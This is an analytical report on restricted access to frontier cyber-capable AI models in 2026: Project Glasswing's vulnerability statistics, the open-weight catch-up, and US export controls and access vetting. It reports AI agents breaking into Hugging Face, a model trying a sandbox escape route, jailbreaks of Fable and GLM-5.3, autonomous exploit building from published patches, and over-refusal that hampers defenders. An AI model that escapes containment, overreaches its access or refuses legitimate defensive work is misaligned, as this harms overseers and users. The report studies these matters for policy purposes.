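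Anthropic has published much more about its own scans of open-source software, which had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. The table combines its May report with later figures from its public dashboard, as recorded in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

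| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers or Anthropic | 1,752, all rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, some without prior checking | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number partly to its policy of normally giving maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. That explanation was weaker by November, though many of the reports were still recent. Anthropic also said that it probably missed some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them, and that Mythos was adding work for people who already had too much.

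The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check its count against the ledger. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already noted in September that the dashboard gave 421 patches and the ledger 202.

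Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the 217 as the total number of flaws that Project Glasswing had fixed in seven months. This is certainly too low, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 in April. The ledger evidently omits many of the repairs that partners made to their own code, which may account for most of the programme's benefit and are the hardest for outsiders to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the data "fishy" and objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Partners could publish how many flaws they have fixed without giving details of the unpatched ones.

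The flaws are also less serious on average than the model's ratings suggest. Garrity found that where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had classed 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had classed 51.3% that way. The outside reviewers were closer to the maintainers, agreeing with 62% of the 1,752 high or critical ratings that Mythos had given by May.

### Mozilla's work on Firefox

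Mozilla's engineers have given the most detailed account of the model in use, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. They had already built a system around an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6. The system pointed the model at one file at a time, told it there was a bug somewhere in the code, and had it write and run a test to prove the bug was real. When Mythos Preview arrived, they could simply swap it in.

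Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the bugs it described were 15 and 20 years old. It shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, a number few open-source projects could match.

Even with a highly rated flaw, an attacker usually needs several others to take over someone's computer, because Firefox runs web pages in closed-off processes. Mozilla normally assumes that any flaw could be exploited. This is quicker than building exploits to check, but it means nobody knows how many usable attacks the 271 fixes prevented. Mozilla also saw in its logs that the model repeatedly tried one escape route that an earlier redesign had closed. That redesign protects against flaws nobody has found yet, so it will keep working after attackers get a better model.

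Companies fixing their own code with public models have also been quick. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of its public beta. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw.

### How long did the lead last?

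When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. The first company to do so took about three weeks. Attackers still faced limits after that, because the first comparable models had safeguards and their developers could close accounts.

| Model | Who could use it | Evidence of similar skill | Time since 7 April |
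|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The public, with safeguards | Finished AISI's simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview | 23 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The public, with safeguards | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Nine weeks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Anyone, by download | Finished the same attack in 1 of 10 runs, but was much weaker at writing exploits | Under four months |
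| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Anyone, by download | Built complete exploits by itself in Anthropic's tests | Four to five months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Anyone, by download | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three new AISI simulations | About seven months |

AISI's simulation, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had finished it before Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took GPT-5.5's result to mean that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But ten runs are too few to rank two models, because a model that succeeds in three could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten runs and completed a second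 simulation that no model had previously solved (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Kimi K3, the first downloadable model to finish The Last Ones, was less capable than the leading American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the simulation on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's V8, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. The simulation is also easier than a real company's network, since it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

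Anthropic says its lead ended with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this outcome, so it is not neutral, but its claim also meant admitting that it had lost its head start.

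An index by the research organisation Epoch AI gives a slightly longer lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the gap is measured from GLM-5.3's release, those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. On this measure, attackers still had no open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview in August.

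On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, was the first downloadable model to perform at Mythos 5's level. On one simulated network, Kimi finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two, but neither model finished the hardest network. The new networks had better defences than the old ones, including real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

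Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lead over downloadable models was about five months. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, and it thinks this has broadly held. Models now improve more in that time than they used to. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

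Few defenders had Mythos for the whole of its lead over GLM-5.3, a Chinese model available to everyone. The first 50 or so organisations had Mythos for at least four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and the 150 that Anthropic added on 2 June had it for less than three. Security teams that applied in October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, got access only after GLM-5.3 was out. Before that, they would have had to rely on public models or scanning products.

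By late August, around the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 4,576 open-source flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, about 9% of that number. Any patches the dashboard missed would raise this share, which also excludes what partners fixed themselves.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

If public models could already find the same flaws, restricting Mythos withheld less from attackers than Anthropic suggested. Schneier called the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". In a much-discussed test, the security company AISLE tried eight small open models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight flagged it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (*Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*).

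How much this proves depends on how much code the models had to search. Recognising a mistake in a short passage is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system, where the model also has to avoid raising thousands of false alarms. A test that starts from a known flaw can't measure that ability. The small models also proposed ways to exploit the flaw, but a plausible plan may not work in practice.

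What happened to the flaws themselves is better evidence. VulnCheck counted two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, though some could be repeats from Anthropic's own scans. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with serious flaws before it publishes them.

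So Schneier was at least partly right about finding flaws, and more so as the year went on. By September, Anthropic's own tests showed that its public Claude Opus 5 matched Mythos at finding crashes in open-source software. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but it credits its improved methods as well as the better model. At writing exploits, however, Mythos kept a large advantage over Opus, and Kimi K3 did worst there too. The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

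### From a published fix to a working attack

A patch can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that interval, known as the patch gap. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then let it work without help.

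GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The attack could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, and the same approach failed on Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

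Published fixes alone weren't enough for the model to get out of Firefox's closed-off process. Each time, it rediscovered the same unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with Mythos since the spring, with more people and better tools than almost any other project, yet a free model found a flaw that Mozilla had missed. Mozilla had said that it had not found all the remaining bugs.

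Every fix that Mythos helps to make in public code hints at the original flaw to anyone with a good enough model, so a burst of patches is safest if users receive them quickly. Restricting the model does not shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. Software makers could shorten that delay regardless of what AI companies do.

### The cost to defenders

Restrictions slow down legitimate work, but most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, but gave no number. Developers publish how often their safeguards intervene, but those rates don't show how many hours a security team lost or whether a flaw stayed unpatched as a result.

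The downside of restricting access also looks different now that downloadable models have caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without a jailbreak. A criminal can use it for an attack, while the American models still refuse requests from honest testers who haven't been approved. Those testers can download Kimi too, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can benefit defenders. But some employers won't give a Chinese model access to their code, and few small firms own the hardware to run one.

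The problem for maintainers is too many reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos early on. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Anthropic's reviewers are also far behind. They checked 1,368 suspected flaws between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, and the models keep finding more. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Maintainers get reports sooner but have to check them themselves. VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports on curl, its developers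 had rejected 19 by November, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine.

Anthropic counts 94% of reviewed findings as real. The curl figures are much worse, but the two are not directly comparable, because curl is one heavily examined project and its developers were deciding whether each report described a security problem in their program. An outside reviewer may confirm that a bug exists without knowing that no attacker could reach it.

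Most of this burden comes from models that find flaws faster than people can fix them, not from restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, maintainers would probably have received even more reports, checked less carefully. Restriction let one company control the flow of reports, and maintainers were able to ask it for fewer.

### What attackers have done

Attackers used AI before Mythos existed. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen adds that suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. In May, Google documented an exploit developed with AI's help for a previously unknown flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini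 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

These cases show that people use AI in attacks, but not that a restricted model would have made the attacks worse or that an open model made them possible. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April reportedly avoided cyberattacks. Vetting customers could not have prevented OpenAI's own agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

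Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a reason to doubt that Mythos was ever so dangerous. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Most flaws are never exploited anyway, and the catalogue includes only disclosed flaws. The thousands of confirmed flaws that are not yet fixed are the most worrying.

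### Would open release have been worse?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has made the most direct argument that restricting access does not protect anyone. He wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public sign of disaster.

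A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including some in GitLab, a software development platform, along with reports of more hacking. People called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to the original view but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects a costly period in which the industry has to change how it handles software. Disclosures aren't attacks, and they would also increase if defenders were finding more flaws.

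I don't think GLM-5.3 can settle the argument in Lambert's favour, and neither can October settle it against him.

 

GLM-5.3 arrived after the makers of the most widely used software had spent at least four months using Mythos to look for flaws. We would expect a quiet September whether that head start worked or Mythos was never very dangerous.

Other comparisons are not much more reliable. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members because their software was important, and many have large security departments, so they would probably have done better than other organisations even without Mythos. Victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, because attackers hide their tools. An open release would also have helped attackers and defenders at once. Hundreds of thousands of defenders could have started searching for vulnerabilities in April instead of waiting for approval or a new product, but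 the number of people able to write and check patches would have stayed the same.

Researchers could still measure part of the effect. They could give GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro two versions of the same program, one from early April and one from August, and count the working exploits it builds against each. Repeating this for similar programs whose makers never had Mythos would help separate the effect of early access from that of ordinary maintenance. The result would show how many possible attacks early access had blocked, but not how many anyone would have carried out.

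## What happens when a government decides who gets access?

In June 2026 the US government stepped in twice to limit who could use a new AI model. It ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers first. The public got Fable back after 19 days and got Sol after 13. The government has since set up a voluntary review of new models before release, but it has not published the rules, including how it helps choose the first users.

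### Executive Order 14409

By May, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

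President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump had walked away from in May, allowed 90 days.

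The order counts the 30 days from the planned release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

None of this is compulsory, and the order rules out using the review as the basis for a mandatory licence or permit to release a model. The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven days in, before a process had been agreed.

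### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied in every country, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

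Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods, software and know-how from leaving the country without a licence. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

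The law firm Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

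It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

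Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce that access gives away the technology itself, since a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt probably isn't an export just because a rival could train a model on the answer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology. That would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

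In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

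Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never decide whether the department had the power to impose it.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said it could now supply the model to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. GovCon Wire reported that Commerce did not disclose the number of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

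Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos. Limiting access to a short list of known users reduces the risk of misuse even when a model has fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) interpreted the decision as a sign that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits.

OpenAI announced its own restriction the same day, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before launch. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. There were about 20 partners, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI did not name any publicly.

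Commerce dropped the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed admitting the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

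Anthropic made two kinds of concession. It added the classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak but also flagged more harmless coding. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic would provide staff and computing power for testing, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It presented these as its own commitments, and some continued existing work, so they differ from licence conditions.

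Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The table separates what the government required in these weeks from what it requested.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump asked developers to offer models for review | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsory |
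| 12 June | Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans | Anthropic's way of complying; the letter covered only foreigners |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted selected Mythos 5 partners | Exemption from a compulsory rule |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | End of the compulsory rule |
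| 9 July | OpenAI released Sol to the public | No licence required |

### Was there a good reason to intervene?

The administration acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a broader jailbreak could have given any customer the capabilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. Officials could reasonably have worried that the reported jailbreak was the first sign of a broader one. Unlike a suspension, which they could reverse in a few weeks, an exploit couldn't be taken back once someone had it.

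Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former chief security officer of Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action". Mayer Brown, however, thought the models' reported offensive skills gave a factual basis for the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence. The two views are compatible because Mayer Brown was considering what the models could do in the wrong hands, while Stamos was considering what Amazon's technique had unlocked.

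On the second point, the evidence favours Stamos. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could also find the vulnerabilities in the report, remained on sale throughout. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the directive, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

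The directive was also poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable available to American criminals while cutting off its own foreign security researchers. The measure was effective against the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. But it objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and said the same standard would halt almost all new frontier models. That prediction is probably right, since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

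OpenAI objected to the approval process. It called the limited preview a short-term step and said this kind of government access shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, because it loses sales during any delay. It acknowledged some benefit from starting small, since the preview would show whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. A developer can run a small preview without letting the government influence who takes part.

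OpenAI accepted the restriction because it thought doing so was the best way to get a wider release within weeks. The request had no stated legal force, but it came two weeks after the government took a competitor's newest models off the market. Any company in OpenAI's position would have had to consider what might happen if it refused.

Politicians and advisers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding access company by company, with no law or oversight. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming officials about Mythos in April, though Sacks acknowledged that the warning was partly true. By 17 July, just after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Sacks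 was warning that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Accounts of the partner list conflict. OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' names with the government, while news reports described them as customers the administration had approved. On 17 July, a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. One source said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner.

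A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the administration does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official said any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

The denial is accurate about the executive order, which creates no power to approve a release. But it doesn't fit what happened in June, when Anthropic needed the government's permission to supply Mythos 5 to anyone on the partner list. The order also provides for developers and the government to select early partners together, without specifying what happens if they disagree.

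One of CNBC's sources may have been wrong to say that the government would exercise control through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) describes Gold Eagle as voluntary and separate from the order's process for reviewing models.

The administration reviewed its framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but chose not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the list, but nobody outside the administration knew how it worked.

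A bank that wants to be a trusted partner can't tell what it has to prove, or whether to approach the government or the developer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires a lot of paperwork, but it does list the certificates it accepts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on the work an organisation does. It also objects to the NSA both setting the threshold for a covered model and deciding which models cross it. It suggests that independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department could check the assessments, though this would take extra time.

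Publishing the tests could show attackers what the government can detect, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks are a fair reason to keep the tests classified, but a much weaker reason to hide how a hospital or power company can apply for early access.

### The government's role since August

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the August meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, which can last 30 days, the developer is supposed to limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who uses it.

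These conditions would reduce the risks of internal use only shortly before release, because the government encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. A developer could use an early version for months before the review began. The review also excludes open models, so it can delay an American company's model but not one like Kimi K3.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That term overstates the law, because a developer can still decline the review, but it better describes the pressure on developers, who know that the government has used export controls before and has not ruled out using them again.

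Outside testers may also have to wait. In late September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, on the grounds that both companies are American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the British testers have to wait for a 30-day review and the launch date stays the same, they will have less time to find problems.

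Once a model is on sale, the government seems to have a smaller part in choosing its users. It helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's guidance mentions no government role in the two lower cyber tiers. As far as the guidance shows, a bug bounty hunter can therefore get Claude Mythos 5.2 without any official considering the application. The predictions in July that the government would take over company programmes have not come true for most of Anthropic's applicants. The government's influence over early access to unreleased models is still hard to judge.

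### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate what developers do with a restricted model, but neither chooses who may use it.

Under the AI Act, a developer's main duties for a general-purpose model begin when it first supplies the model on the EU market in the course of business, even for free. The Act makes no exception for supplying only a few selected customers, so supplying Mythos to a single European bank could trigger these duties. If a model poses systemic risks, the developer must test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duties generally don't apply to purely internal use, unless the model is essential to a product or service for others or its use affects people's rights.

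California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model. A programme such as Glasswing, whose members use the model to secure their own software, would be hard to fit within that exception. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about dangers from a model that the public doesn't know exists, but the summaries are exempt from its public records law.

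## Who is left out, and what would make access fairer?

By December 2026, almost anyone who defended software professionally could apply for some version of a restricted model. Three groups had still fared worse than large American technology companies: small organisations and volunteer programmers, institutions outside the United States, and security companies whose rivals got access before them. The developers' rules are only part of the reason. The US government caused much of the delay for foreign institutions, and many small organisations lack the staff to use a restricted model well, even with approval.

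### Small organisations and volunteer maintainers

Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often hold sensitive data or run critical systems but spend too little on security. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". Many were fairly safe while skilled human attackers were scarce, but AI could make it cheap to attack all of them. They compete for specialists with banks that pay more, and security vendors have little incentive to build products for a small, fragmented market.

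Anthropic's rules let a hospital apply for Defense Access without any security certificates, as long as it meets the login rules. Using the model after approval is harder. Someone has to check what it finds, and the hospital can't repair most of the software it runs, because it bought that software from suppliers. Even a correct patch can interrupt a system that doctors are using.

Anthropic's closest answer to this problem is its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides on-site engineers, models and threat research. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 8 October and conceded that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Ee and Kraprayoon had called for something similar in June, but with publicly funded engineers. The programme starts with government systems and the technology behind power grids, water systems and transport. Hospitals are not included at first,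 so for now they depend mainly on what they can buy from an approved security firm.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can repair their own code, but they may have no budget and little spare time. A maintainer who gets Defense Access on Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan has to buy usage credits to run Claude Mythos. The Max plan includes some Mythos use but costs up to $200 a month. AI developers have offered several kinds of help.

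| Scheme, 2026 | Who qualifies | What they get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Open Source, February | Maintainers of projects with 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads | Six months of Claude Max | At most 10,000 people |
| Codex for Open Source, March | Core maintainers; OpenAI gave no exact threshold | Six months of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI's code scanner on conditions | Ends after six months |
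| Defender Advantage Fund, August | Organisations that help open-source projects with security | A share of $35 million in Claude credits | A few large pilot grants first |
| OSS Scanner, October | Open-source projects that sign up | Free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models | Maintainers must check the findings themselves |

*Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) compared the two subscription offers, and The New Stack reported the limit of 10,000 people. Stars are bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub, and npm is the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Stars and npm downloads measure popularity, so they can miss an obscure non-JavaScript library that thousands of programs depend on. OpenAI's form asks for similar figures but also lets applicants explain why their project matters.

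The timing was also unlucky. For a maintainer who accepted Anthropic's offer in March, the six free months would have ended in September, a few weeks before the company opened Mythos to individual applicants. Unless Anthropic renewed the plan, the maintainer would have had to start paying just as the plan became most useful for security.

The Defender Advantage Fund is large but will reach few maintainers directly. If Anthropic divided the $35 million evenly among the roughly 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned by May, each would get about $35,000 in credits. Instead, it is starting with a small number of bigger grants to organisations that patch widely used projects, automate repairs in ways that others can copy, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. This is reasonable because a method that works for one project can spread to others.

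Cash is more flexible. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic and said the money would help fund build systems and security processes. The Next Web (2026) called patching the real bottleneck and noted that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would start requiring vulnerability reports three weeks after the fund's launch. OSS Scanner probably reaches more projects than any of the other schemes.

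### Institutions outside the United States

The first Glasswing members were mostly large US firms, as Ee and Kraprayoon pointed out. The June expansion was much broader. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries included, and named Samsung, the payments network Swift and the Belgian financial company Euroclear as new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited the newspaper's report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

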